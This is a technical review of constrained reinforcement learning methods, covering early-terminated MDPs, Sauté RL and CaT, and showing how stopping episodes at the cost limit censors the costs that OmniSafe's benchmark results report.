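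*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares standardizing the reward and costs before and after mixing them. The method builds on GRPO, which trains language models without a critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses each answer's standardized score within that group as its advantage. The paper proves that mixing first gives a standardized cost the weight $\lambda_k \sigma_{C_k}/\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_{C_k}$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the cost and the mixed signal, while standardizing first gives it the weight $\lambda_k$.

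The shared denominator $\sigma_S$ divides every term in a group equally, so it can't distort the balance between reward and cost within that group, although Girgis and colleagues argue that it does. Mixing the reward and cost advantages before standardizing keeps the balance that λ sets in raw units, while standardizing each one first sets a new balance in standardized units. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that standardizing first no longer matches the original Lagrangian objective exactly. The denominator does change how much each group counts, since a group with nearly identical scores gets a small denominator and a large update.

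Their experiments still show that the order of mixing and standardizing matters. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. Mixing first drove both violation rates almost to zero early in training, even with small multipliers. Standardizing first let the rates rise towards the limits of 1% and gave more stable learning across five seeds. With fixed weights instead of adaptive ones, mixing first nearly eliminated contact with lava at a lava weight of only 0.01. The costs in this task varied more than the mixed signal, so standardizing first reduced the pressure to reduce costs, the opposite of its effect on the walking robot.

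In a driving benchmark, standardizing first raised the share of scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%, against a target of 99%. The score for progress along the route fell from 0.868 to 0.796. On grade-school maths problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded a language model for short answers and made correctness a constraint. With a seven-billion-parameter model, standardizing first raised correctness from 73.1% to 88.7%, but the average answer grew from 120 to 257 tokens. In both tasks, part of the improvement in meeting the constraints came from giving up reward.

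## Ending the episode when the limit is broken

A Lagrangian program lets the agent continue after an unsafe step and penalizes the step through λ. A blunter option is to end the episode. The agent then loses any reward it could still have earned, which acts as a penalty. Robot simulators have long done this when a walking robot falls over, mostly to speed up learning. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) turned this practice into a general method for constrained problems in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* and gave conditions under which it finds the right policy.

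### The early-terminated MDP

The method converts a CMDP with a fixed episode length into an ordinary decision process without a constraint, the early-terminated MDP (ET-MDP). Sun and colleagues add an end state, $s_e$, that the agent can't leave. They also add the running total of cost, $b_t = \sum_{k \le t} c_k$, to the state, because the next transition depends on it. While the total is at most d, nothing changes. Once it exceeds d, the agent moves to $s_e$ and receives the termination reward $r_e$:

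$$r'(s,b,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } b \le d \\ r_e & \text{if } b > d \end{cases}$$

Taken literally, this formula applies $r_e$ at every remaining step, while the proof and the pseudocode apply it once. With $r_e$ = −1 and 500 steps left, the formula gives a total of −500 instead of −1.

Any standard RL algorithm can train on the ET-MDP, because the ET-MDP has no separate cost constraint. The program needs no cost critic, cost discount factor or λ, but the programmer has to choose a stopping rule and a value for $r_e$.

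### When the ET-MDP has the right answer

Proposition 1 in the paper states that the best policy for the ET-MDP is also the best policy for the CMDP if $r_e$ is low enough. A policy that keeps the limit never reaches the end state, so it earns the same in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit at step h keeps only its reward up to that point, plus $r_e$. The best achievable value is therefore

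$$V^*_{ET} = \max\Big\{ \max_{\pi \text{ safe}} \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t, \;\; \max_{\pi \text{ unsafe}} \Big( \sum_{t=1}^{h} r_t + r_e \Big) \Big\}$$

and a low $r_e$ makes the safe term the larger one. If the best safe policy earns 10 and a reckless one earns 14 before it breaks the limit, $r_e$ has to be below −4. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 1,000 steps per episode, any value below −1,000 is enough, provided that some policy can keep the limit at all.

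The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, so a fixed policy always produces the same episode from a given start and breaks the limit either always or never. If the dynamics are random, a policy may break the limit only occasionally, and no single $r_e$ rules out every such policy. Suppose a shortcut adds 2 to the return but makes the robot break the limit in 1% of episodes, and each early stop loses 10 in later reward. The agent avoids the shortcut only if 0.01 × (10 − $r_e$) > 2, so $r_e$ must be below −190. If the shortcut breaks the limit in 0.01% of episodes, $r_e$ must be below −19,990.

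The usual CMDP would allow such a shortcut because it limits only the expected cost and, as *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) notes, doesn't require every episode to stay within the limit. An ET-MDP with a very low $r_e$ does require this, so it solves a stricter problem, where the best reward can be much lower.

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-state example in which limiting the cost of every episode, rather than the expected cost, lowers the achievable reward even with deterministic dynamics. Two routes each earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. If the limit applies to every episode, the agent can take only the third route and earns 3. If it applies to expected cost, the agent can also toss a fair coin between a route with cost 5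 and the one with cost 3, which gives an expected cost of exactly 4 and an expected reward of 5.5. The proposition therefore fails for randomized policies too, unless the limit applies to each episode.

### Two stopping rules under one name

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists two algorithms under the heading ET-MDP, PPOEarlyTerminated and TRPOEarlyTerminated, and cites Sun's paper for both. They follow the definition above and stop an episode once its total cost passes the limit. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues use a stricter rule, which they call a tightened approximation. They set the limit to 0 and stop the episode at the first cost, even on tasks with an official limit of 25 or 50.

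The two rules produce very different training data. Suppose each step is unsafe with probability 0.025, independently of the others. If the program ends an episode at the first cost, the average episode lasts 40 steps and only 8% reach step 100. If it ends an episode when the total cost passes 25, the 26th unsafe step comes at step 1,040 on average, so a little over half of episodes run to their full 1,000 steps.

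The two rules have the same effect when the limit is smaller than a single cost. In PointGather, where the agent collects apples while avoiding bombs, the limit is 0.1 and each bomb has a cost of 1, so both rules stop the episode at the first bomb. The official constraint allows an average of one bomb every ten episodes, so both rules are stricter than the benchmark.

Ending an episode based on its total cost also requires the agent to know how much cost it has accumulated. A robot that has used all 25 units of its budget should stay much farther from a hazard than one that has used none. However, the ET-MDP as defined only considers policies that ignore the running total. Jiang and colleagues point out in a preprint, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), that such policies are generally not optimal under a limit on every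 episode, and may not satisfy the limit. Sun and colleagues accept this in practice, and recommend adding the remaining budget and the remaining time to the state for tasks with a positive limit.

On a car navigation task, they then compared this extended state with the tightened approximation, which ends the episode at the first cost. The approximation gave lower cost and higher reward. In theory a stricter rule can't raise the best achievable reward, so the gain must come from better learning. The extended state adds two inputs that the networks must learn to use, and a policy with a cost budget has more ways to go wrong.

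The paper gives a counterexample in which the approximation fails. An agent starts inside a rectangle whose border is a hazard, and the goal lies outside. The limit is 1, and the original rule ends the episode only when the total cost exceeds the limit, so the agent can cross the border once. If the episode instead ends at the first cost, the agent never experiences anything beyond the border and can't learn to reach the goal. Sun and colleagues suspect that such cases are rare in practice, but any robot that has to pass through a mildly hazardous area to do its job would be one.

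### Fewer states and a hidden penalty

Early termination saves training steps, because the agent doesn't practise behaviour that a safe policy will never need. Sun and colleagues give a bound for the case in which unsafe states form a region that the agent can't leave. In the worst case, the reward lost during learning is larger without termination by a factor of at least

$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

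where |S| is the number of states and $|S_c|$ the number of unsafe ones. With 100 states, 40 of them unsafe, the factor is 100/61, or about 1.6. The worst case for the CMDP comes from a problem whose constraint rules out no policy, however, so the bound says little about any particular task.

The drawback is that the agent also sees fewer safe states. In a simulated room with lava around the start, a random agent that ignores the lava wanders over the whole map. If entering the lava ends the episode, the agent stays near the start and collects no data about the far side, even if a safe path leads there.

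The termination reward is also a penalty weight under another name. If a violation ends the episode, the reward critic's target for that step is $r + r_e$, whereas it would otherwise have been $r + \gamma V_R(s')$. The violation therefore costs the agent

$$\gamma V_R(s') - r_e$$

which plays the role of λ for a violation with a cost of 1. With γ = 0.99 and $r_e$ = −1, this hidden λ is 1 at the start of training, when the critic predicts nothing. It grows to about 3 when the expected future reward is 2, and to about 21 when it is 20. Unlike a real multiplier, it doesn't respond to the measured cost. It rises because the policy gets better at the task, and it is larger in states with good prospects than in poor ones.

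The effect of $r_e$ therefore depends on the size of the task's rewards. If the reward is 1 per step and γ = 0.99, ending the episode removes about 99 in discounted future reward, so an $r_e$ of −1 changes almost nothing. When rewards are small, $r_e$ makes up most of the penalty.

If rewards are negative, an agent can get a higher return by ending the episode early. Sun and colleagues' maze gives a reward of −0.1 for every step away from the goal, in episodes of 32 steps, so an agent that never finds the goal gets −3.2. If $r_e$ were 0, an agent that walked into the lava after five steps would get −0.5, so it would learn to do that. With their choice of $r_e$ = −10, walking into the lava gives −10.5, so staying alive is better.

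Even this margin depends on how the code handles the time limit. If the critic bootstraps past the 32nd step, as it should after a truncation, wandering forever has a value of −0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = −10, almost the same as dying. A general safeguard is to keep $r_e$ well below the worst possible value of continuing. Another is to add a constant to every reward so that none is negative, but this also increases the hidden penalty, because every future step becomes worth more.

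### What the critics should predict at an early end

The incentives above depend on the code treating a violation as a termination, after which OmniSafe counts no future reward or cost. If the code ends the episode but reports a truncation, the estimate still includes the predicted future reward, which removes most of the penalty. With a predicted future reward of 20 and $r_e$ = −1, a violation lowers the estimated return by about 21 when reported as a termination and by about 1 when reported as a truncation.

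The pseudocode by Sun and colleagues leaves this step out. Its critic target is the reward, including $r_e$, plus the discounted prediction for the next state, even when the episode ends. That next state would be inside the lava, where the agent never acts, so there would be no data to correct the prediction. The implementation builds on the published code of TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. That code does switch off the prediction at terminal states, so the omission may be only in the pseudocode.

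Setting the value after termination to zero is more doubtful for the cost critic. Suppose a program combines termination with a Lagrange multiplier, and a robot enters a hazard zone that takes ten unsafe steps to cross. Without termination, the critic learns a future cost of about 9.6 at $\gamma_c$ = 0.99. If the first unsafe step ends the episode, the critic learns a cost of 1. Termination therefore weakens the cost term while adding a separate penalty through lost reward, and the final λ no longer measures how much reward the agent gives up for safety.

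A rule based on the total can create a worse incentive. Suppose the robot is inside the zone with its cost budget nearly used up, its future reward is worth 2, its future cost is 9.6 and λ is 1. Continuing is worth 2 − 9.6 = −7.6. Breaking the limit at once gives a λ-weighted cost of 1 and $r_e$ = −1, for a total value of about −2, so the policy learns to end the episode by acting unsafely. This can happen even when all the rewards are positive, because the penalty makes the combined signal negative.

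The problem disappears if the end of the episode is the cost event. *SafeExplorer* (2026) sets up its OmniSafe baselines this way. A fall gives a cost of 1 and ends the episode, reaching the time limit adds no cost, and the cost limit is 0.05. The expected episode cost is then the probability of a fall, which may be at most 5%. Predicting zero future cost after a fall is correct, since a robot can fall only once per episode.

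### What the experiments isolate

Sun and colleagues' main result comes from the maze, in which the agent must reach a goal without touching lava. They report successes out of ten for an easy and a hard version.

| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| ET-MDP with context TD3 | 10/10 | 8/10 |

The gaps are too large to be due to chance, but termination is only one of the differences between the last row and the others. The winning method is off-policy, so it learns more from each step than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which are on-policy. The maze runs lasted about 100,000 steps and the on-policy methods used 1,000 steps per update, so PPO-Lagrangian had around 100 updates to learn both the route and λ.

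The method also adds a recurrent network, the context model, which summarizes the last few steps for the policy and the critic. Sun and colleagues added it to help the policy generalize from the few states it visits when episodes end early. It also helped without termination, where TD3 with the context model did better than plain TD3 on 13 of 16 ordinary control tasks.

In a further maze test, the context model helped a lot when every episode started at the centre of the map, which limits the states the agent visits. This fits the explanation about narrow visitation and suggests that the context model is responsible for much of the maze result. If the TD3 row also used early termination, which the paper doesn't state, adding the context model raised successes in the easy maze from 2 to 10.

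The locomotion runs more nearly isolate the effect of termination. Sun and colleagues trained TD3, with and without the context model, to make three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker and Humanoid) run forward, and compared runs with and without termination after a fall. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright from the training reward, so that the longer episodes without termination didn't collect more of it. Both versions learned to move only with termination. The fastest policy in these tasks doesn't fall anyway, so the result shows that termination speeds up learning, but not that it enforces a limit that conflicts with the reward.

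On the navigation tasks, where the limit does conflict with the reward, the method reached the highest reward at a low cost. The first-cost rule complicates this comparison because it also changes how much cost an episode can accumulate.

The only experiment that varies $r_e$ used the car and point-robot navigation tasks and PointGather. Lower values gave lower cost and slightly lower return, with and without the context model, as expected of a penalty weight. The main results used −10 in the maze and −1 everywhere else. A fixed −1 can't satisfy the proposition's condition on tasks with random layouts, and instead trades reward against violations, as a fixed λ would.

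### Changing the reward while the episode continues

A program can penalize an episode for exceeding the limit without ending it early. The oldest way is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step, but this penalizes an episode with 5 unsafe steps even if 25 are allowed. Two newer methods track the running total of unsafe steps to penalize only the episodes that exceed the limit.

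*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining share of the budget to the state. This share starts at 1 and falls by c/d with each cost c, where d is the budget. With a budget of 25 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, it is 0.6 after 10 unsafe steps. The agent receives its normal reward while the share is zero or more, and a fixed reward of −n on every remaining step once it is negative. Sootla and colleagues show that, as n grows, the best value under this rule approaches the best value for the problem with a limit on every episode. Their proof covers random dynamics, which Sun's proposition leaves out.

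The total penalty depends on how many steps remain. An agent that breaks the limit 800 steps before the end receives the penalty n 800 times, but only five times if it breaks the limit 5 steps before the end. With a small n, a policy could therefore gain by ignoring the limit in the last few steps. A very large n causes other problems. On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with extreme costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, because the normal task signal lies between 0 and 1.

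They tested the method on a pendulum that has to swing upright with a budget of 30. When trained this way, PPO, TRPO (the algorithm on which CPO builds) and SAC kept every test episode within the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions exceeded it in some episodes. The paper describes the results for PPO, TRPO and SAC as safety with probability one. If each of the five seeds contributed 100 test episodes, zero violations would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

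An expected-cost limit allows a policy to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others, as CPO and Lagrangian TRPO did on the double pendulum while meeting the limit on average. On Safety Gym tasks, Sauté TRPO exceeded the limit in only a few episodes, while the other two exceeded it regularly. Sauté TRPO's average reward was lower, mostly because its policy abandoned the task to stay safe in a few episodes.

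Removing the budget from the state made the double-pendulum policy far too cautious, and it left much of its budget unspent. The same change made little difference on the single pendulum, because every episode started from nearly the same position and used up its budget at a similar pace. A programmer who tested only the single pendulum might conclude that including the budget in the state is useless.

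OmniSafe's version of Sauté differs from the paper in two ways that can affect results. Once the limit is broken, it replaces the reward with the setting `unsafe_reward`, which is zero or negative. If this is 0 and the task's step rewards are negative, the agent gains by breaking the limit, as it does with early termination. The code also converts the budget to a discounted one, which involves dividing by one minus the discount factor. Sootla and colleagues used a discount factor of exactly 1 in their experiments, which would make OmniSafe divide by zero. With a discount factor below 1, early costs use up more of the budget than late ones.

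Jiang and colleagues also add the accumulated cost to the state, but they keep the normal reward and subtract a penalty from it. On the step where the accumulated cost first exceeds the limit, the penalty is λ times the whole accumulated cost. On each later step, it is λ times that step's cost. With a limit of 25, an episode with a total cost of 25 has no penalty, and one with a total cost of 26 has a penalty of 26λ. Another version penalizes only the excess, so a total cost of 26 gives a penalty of λ.

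In the six-state example, the high-cost routes are worth 8 − 5λ. A Lagrangian method values the low-cost route at 3 − 3λ, so it prefers that route only when λ is above 2.5. Jiang and colleagues don't penalize the low-cost route, so it keeps its full value of 3 and is preferred whenever λ is above 1. They also report a higher reward for both penalty methods (4) than for a hard limit (3), but the gap exists only because they made the penalty methods take each route at least 10% of the time. The expected cost they give for that policy, 3.8, is also wrong, since the stated costs work out at 3.4.

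The formula divides each penalty by $\gamma^t$ so that discounting doesn't shrink the penalties for late violations. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies a penalty on the last of 1,000 steps by about 23,000, which would be hard for any critic to fit. In navigation tasks with a limit of 15, Safe SAC, which uses these penalties, earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limit. It also uses two cost critics to block actions whose predicted total cost is too high, so this result doesn't show what the penalties achieve alone.

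### Ending episodes with a probability

Legged robots are a hard case for early termination, because they have many limits at once and an untrained robot breaks some of them on almost every step. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", end the future reward only with a certain probability, which grows with the size of the violation:

$$p_t = \max_i \; p_i^{\max} \; \text{clip}\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\Big)$$

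Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability that limit i can cause. The program multiplies the reward by $1 - p_t$ and passes $p_t$ to PPO in place of the usual 0 or 1 for the end of the episode, without resetting the simulator. The critic's target becomes $(1 - p_t)(r + \gamma V_R(s'))$, so a violation reduces the agent's expected return by a fraction $p_t$.

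Suppose a joint applies a torque of 3.5 newton-metres against a limit of 3, the largest recent excess is 2, and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then $p_t$ is 0.25 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.0625. One such step removes 6% of the future reward, and ten in a row remove 48%. If the largest recent excess later drops to 0.5, the same violation removes 25% in a single step. CaT therefore penalizes the same violation more heavily as the robot improves.

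Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p^{\max}$ = 1 for dangerous events such as the robot's body hitting the ground. For the other constraints, they raised $p^{\max}$ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could make mistakes and learn to recover from them. They trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in simulation under more than 60 constraints, using four seeds per method.

| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
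|---|---|---|
| Stop at any violation (ET-MDP rule) | 0 | not reported |
| CaT with $p^{\max}$ = 1 for every constraint | 0 | not reported |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The ET-MDP rule failed completely, probably because the robot always broke some limit early on and so never received any reward to learn from. The baseline uses PPO without the recurrent network that Sun and colleagues considered necessary, so it tests only their stopping rule. But CaT with every probability at its maximum, in the row below, also earned nothing, and it differs from the successful version only in $p^{\max}$. That comparison is the clearest published evidence that harsh termination can prevent learning.

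The comparison with N-P3O is less direct because Chane-Sane and colleagues reimplemented that method and had to turn two constraints into rewards to make it converge. On the real robot, CaT policies crossed stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

Like the ET-MDP, CaT assumes that rewards are never negative, because when the expected future return is negative, a 25% chance of ending the episode raises the expected return. CaT also has no cost limit that a programmer can set. How often the trained robot violates a constraint depends on $p^{\max}$, the reward scale and the discount factor. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which trains a legged robot with CaT, notes that the best policy still violates constraints whenever the extra reward outweighs the expected loss from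 termination.

Researchers have adopted the method widely despite this, partly because it takes only a few lines of code. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses it for robots that walk and handle objects. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the formulation covers only special cases of constrained reinforcement learning, but says it is sufficient for most robot control. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies it to a spacecraft that has to catch a spinning object. CaT is attractive for this task because it checks each step separately, so the agent can't offset a violent impact by behaving well during the rest of the episode, as it could under an average limit.

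Because CaT takes the maximum over all constraints, a robot that breaks five limits at once is penalized only for the worst one. This keeps 60 constraints from ending every episode immediately, but the robot gains nothing by fixing the other four. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums the violations instead and multiplies future reward by $e^{-k \sum_i c_i}$, where k sets the strictness. At k = 0.1, one violation of size 1 removes about 10% of the future reward and two remove about 18%. Here too, the simulator keeps running after a violation.

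## How stopping early changes the reported cost and return

Ending an episode at the cost limit changes how a program measures a policy as well as how it trains one. Sun and colleagues proposed ending an episode when its total cost passes the limit d. If the program also computes its results from these shortened episodes, the reported cost can't exceed d by more than the cost of one step, whatever the policy would have done next. Statisticians call this censoring, and it means that the reported cost of a shortened episode is only a lower bound on what the full episode would have cost.

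### One policy with two scores

Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 0.1 and earns a reward of 0.02 per step. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, its cost is 100, far over a limit of 25, and its return is 20. If the program ends the episode when the cost reaches 25, the episode stops at step 250 with a cost of 25 and a return of 5.

The cost rate is 0.1 with or without the stopping rule, which should show that the rule has not made the policy safer. But the usual test, $\rho_c T_{ep} \le d$, multiplies the cost rate by the average episode length. The product is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 without the rule, so the policy fails, and 0.1 × 250 = 25 with it, so the policy passes. This product is the average cost per episode, which the rule caps at 25, so every policy passes, even one that ignores cost. A million training steps include 100,000 unsafe steps either way, in 1,000 episodes without the rule and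 4,000 with it.

If episodes end when their cost reaches the limit d, the excess over the limit is always 0. Ray and colleagues report this excess as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's.

The cap can also disable a Lagrange multiplier λ, which rises only when the average episode cost is above d. Adding termination at d to PPO-Lagrangian keeps the measured cost from exceeding d, so a λ that starts near zero stays near zero. The reward lost through termination is then almost the only thing that discourages unsafe steps. Comparing 1,000 times the cost rate with d, instead of the episode cost, would avoid this.

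The table assumes that each step is unsafe with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and that the episode ends when its cost reaches 25. Real violations don't occur at a steady rate such as 0.1 per step.

| True cost over 1,000 steps | Recorded cost | Episodes stopped early | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | under 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 19.7 | 15% | 980 |
| 25 | 23.0 | 53% | 920 |
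| 35 | 24.9 | 97% | 710 |
| 50 | 25.0 | nearly all | 500 |
| 374 | 25.0 | all | 67 |

When the true cost is below about 20, the shortened episodes are nearly as informative as full ones. Above 35, the recorded cost hardly changes, and only the episode length distinguishes a policy somewhat over the limit from one that is unsafe on more than a third of its steps.

An average well below the limit can also mislead if the danger is concentrated in some episodes. Suppose half of the episodes stop at step 100 with a cost of 25, and the other half run all 1,000 steps with a cost of 5. The recorded average is 15. If the dangerous episodes had continued at the same pace, they would have cost 250 each, and the average would be 127.5. The cost rate is also much lower than this, at 30 unsafe steps in 1,100, or about 27 per 1,000, because the dangerous episodes are short and contribute few steps.

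### OmniSafe's early-terminated agents

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives benchmark results for the library's early-terminated versions of PPO and TRPO after 10 million training steps with a cost limit of 25. The 14 tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Eight are navigation tasks, and in the other six a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. The table shows reward followed by cost for five of the 14 tasks.

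| Task | PPO without constraint | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 17.51 / 373.98 | 0.33 / 55.50 | 4.47 / 25.00 |
| PointGoal2 | 25.49 / 159.28 | 1.98 / 41.20 | 6.09 / 25.00 |
| CarGoal1 | 33.41 / 58.06 | 13.27 / 21.72 | 17.92 / 21.60 |
| Ant velocity | 5,977.73 / 958.13 | 3,261.87 / 12.05 | 2,801.53 / 0.23 |
| Humanoid velocity | 9,115.93 / 960.44 | 6,624.46 / 5.87 | 6,321.45 / 0.00 |

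On CarButton1, where a car must press the right buttons and avoid hazards, early termination seems to beat PPO-Lagrangian on both cost and return. Its cost is 25.00 ± 0.00, against 55.5 ± 89.64 for PPO-Lagrangian. Ji and colleagues, who built OmniSafe, explain in a footnote to their paper that the rule is to "stop when the constraint violation value exceeds the set range", so for some of these algorithms "their cost values happen to be exactly 25.00". This is not a coincidence, since the rule guarantees that value whenever every episode reaches the limit. The web page has no such note.

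With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a program that waited for the total to exceed 25 would record 26. The recorded cost is exactly 25, so OmniSafe must end the episode when the total reaches 25, one unsafe step earlier than in the original definition.

When episodes stop at the cost limit, a reported cost with a standard deviation of zero means that every episode reached the limit, not that the policy is consistent. Without this rule, the cost of a policy that averaged 25 unsafe steps in randomly changing layouts would vary between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 5 if the violations were independent. Stopping early moves this variation to episode length and reward. The early-terminated TRPO agent on PointButton2 has a cost of 25.00 ± 0.00 but a reward of 8.35 ± 10.44, so its performance is not stable.

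Unconstrained PPO would get the same cost under the same stopping rule. On CarButton1 it incurs about 0.37 cost per step, so it would reach 25 after about 67 steps, with a reward of about 1.2. The reported cost is therefore not evidence that the early-terminated agent learned any caution. Its reward suggests that it did, because it earned 4.47 before reaching the same cost. That is about 0.18 reward per unit of cost, nearly four times the 0.047 of unconstrained PPO. On PointGoal2 the early-terminated agent's ratio is only about one and a half times that of unconstrained PPO, 0.24 against 0.16.

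The rewards give a rough range for how unsafe the CarButton1 agent would be over a full episode. The best unconstrained algorithm on this task earned 22.16 in an episode, presumably of 1,000 steps. If the early-terminated agent can't collect reward faster than that, it needed at least about 200 steps to earn 4.47. Its 25 unsafe steps then correspond to a cost of between 25 and about 124 per 1,000 steps. PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 55.5 is within that range, so the results don't show which of the two is safer. Early termination's lead in reward is more certain, since a longer episode would probably have added to the 4.47.

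PPO-Lagrangian might have had the lower cost if the same stopping rule had applied to both agents. The standard deviation of its cost is larger than the mean, so a few of its costs must be very high. For example, the figures would roughly fit if one episode in five had a cost of 235 and the rest had a cost of 11. With every episode's cost capped at 25, the average would be about 14.

CarGoal1 shows the same difficulty with reward. The early-terminated PPO agent earned more than PPO-Lagrangian at nearly the same cost. With TRPO, the early-terminated agent earned less than TRPO-Lagrangian (22.09 against 27.04) at a lower cost (17.97 against 26.80). With a recorded average cost of 17.97, as many as 72% of the early-terminated episodes could have hit the limit of 25 (17.97 / 25), and those episodes would have lost the rest of their reward. The gap of about 5 in reward might come from a worse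 policy or from shorter episodes.

The cap also affects rankings, because Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below any agent that stays within it. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on six of the 14 tasks, and TRPO-Lagrangian's on seven. The early-terminated agents stayed within the limit in all 28 results because the cap prevented them from exceeding it.

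### Where the low costs are real

On the running tasks the early-terminated agents mostly stayed far below the limit, and there the numbers are much more trustworthy. A stopped episode contributes 25 to the average and could have cost at most 1,000 if it had continued. The true average is therefore at most 40 times the recorded one:

$$J_C \le \frac{T}{d}\, J_C^{\text{rec}}$$

where T is the full episode length and $J_C^{\text{rec}}$ the recorded average. Any recorded average below 0.625 guarantees a full-length average below 25 for the episodes in the evaluation. The early-terminated PPO agent on Ant, with 0.23, could have had a true cost of at most 9.2. Both Humanoid agents had no unsafe steps at all. Six of the 28 results pass this test, all on running tasks.

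Termination probably works so well here because it strongly rewards slowing down, and these robots rarely incur any cost once they have slowed down. An unconstrained Ant is over the speed limit on about 96% of its steps, so it would reach a cost of 25 after 26 steps, with a reward of roughly 150. Running below the speed limit earns about 2,800. On CarButton1, by contrast, the hazards are scattered around the buttons the car has to reach, and 10 million steps weren't enough to learn a route that avoids them.

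Early termination reduced reward modestly. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, the early-terminated PPO agent earned 14% less on Ant and 5% less on Humanoid. Among the TRPO versions, early termination matched the Lagrangian method on Ant (3,052.63 against 3,041.89) and earned about 3% less on Humanoid, where TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 59.56 ± 117.37. These rewards are comparable too, because almost no episodes stopped early. The swimming robot is an exception among the running tasks. The early-terminated agents had costs of 24.23 and 23.20 and earned about half the reward of the Lagrangian versions, so these results have the same problem as those from the navigation tasks.

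### Signs that the evaluation also stopped early

The analysis above assumes that the published figures come from shortened episodes, which is very likely. OmniSafe describes them as results of an evaluation after training, which could have run every episode to its full length. But 10 of the 28 costs reported with early termination are exactly 25.00 ± 0.00, and none is higher. If a policy's unsafe steps were independent and averaged 25 per full episode, an episode would have a cost of exactly 25 about 8% of the time. The probability of ten such episodes in a row would be about one in 100 billion.

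The early-terminated PPO agent's cost on PointButton1, 24.27 ± 3.95, is less tidy but also fits this pattern. Thirty episodes would give this mean and standard deviation if 29 had stopped at 25 and one had finished with a cost of 3. The number of episodes is a guess, but with a cap of 25, any set of costs with this mean and spread must consist mostly of 25s.

The figures may still come from the training log. The result would be the same, because OmniSafe's standard data-collection code records an episode's return, cost and length when it ends, whether by time limit or termination. The log doesn't include the cost a stopped episode would have accumulated had it continued.

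### Measurements that remain comparable

The simplest remedy is to train with termination but evaluate in the original environment, where every episode runs to its time limit. Thirty evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps add 0.3% to a run of 10 million steps. Both return and cost are then comparable with those of PPO-Lagrangian or CPO.

A full-length evaluation tests the policy in situations it never trained on, because training always stopped at the limit. The policy may behave erratically there, and an agent that takes its remaining budget as an input would receive negative values it has never encountered. Whether this is unfair depends on how the policy will be used. If a supervisor will switch off the real robot at the limit, shortened episodes are the more realistic test, but the same stopping rule should then apply to every algorithm in the comparison. If the robot will carry on, the evaluation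 should also measure its behaviour after the limit.

Computing the cost rate takes no extra simulation. Its threshold should use the fixed length of a full episode instead of the average length in training. The policy in the first example then fails, with a cost rate of 0.1 against a threshold of 0.025. Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate to measures that count only the cost above the limit, because equal total costs usually mean equal risk. Their argument is stronger under termination, where the cost above the limit is always zero. The cost rate still gives too little weight to dangerous episodes that stop quickly, so it is best reported with the share of episodes that hit the limit. In the example where half the episodes were dangerous, that share is 50%, which is a much clearer warning than a cost rate of 27 unsafe steps per 1,000.

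Reporting the average episode length would remove much of the doubt about OmniSafe's results. A cost of 25.00 means 125 unsafe steps per 1,000 if episodes average 200 steps, but 28 if they average 900. OmniSafe's code logs the length along with the return and cost, but the benchmark table leaves it out. When episodes vary in length, the logged averages are slightly biased towards short episodes, because the log omits any episode still running when an epoch ends, and that episode is more likely to be a long, safe one. With a 20,000-step epoch, this omits about one episode in 80 for each simulator if episodes average 250 steps, and none if they all last 1,000 steps.

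The number of episodes is also worth reporting for robots trained outside a simulator, because someone has to return the robot to its starting position after each episode. In the first example, stopping at the limit quadruples the number of resets for the same number of steps.

None of these figures measures how severe the violations are. A robot that brushes the edge of 25 hazards for one step each and a robot that drives into one hazard and stays there both record a cost of 25 when the episode ends. The longest run of consecutive unsafe steps is 1 for the first robot and 25 for the second. But termination cuts the second robot's run short when it might have stayed in the hazard for another 400 steps, so the longest run is informative only in a full-length evaluation. Under the stricter rule that ends the episode at the first cost, the longest run can never exceed 1.

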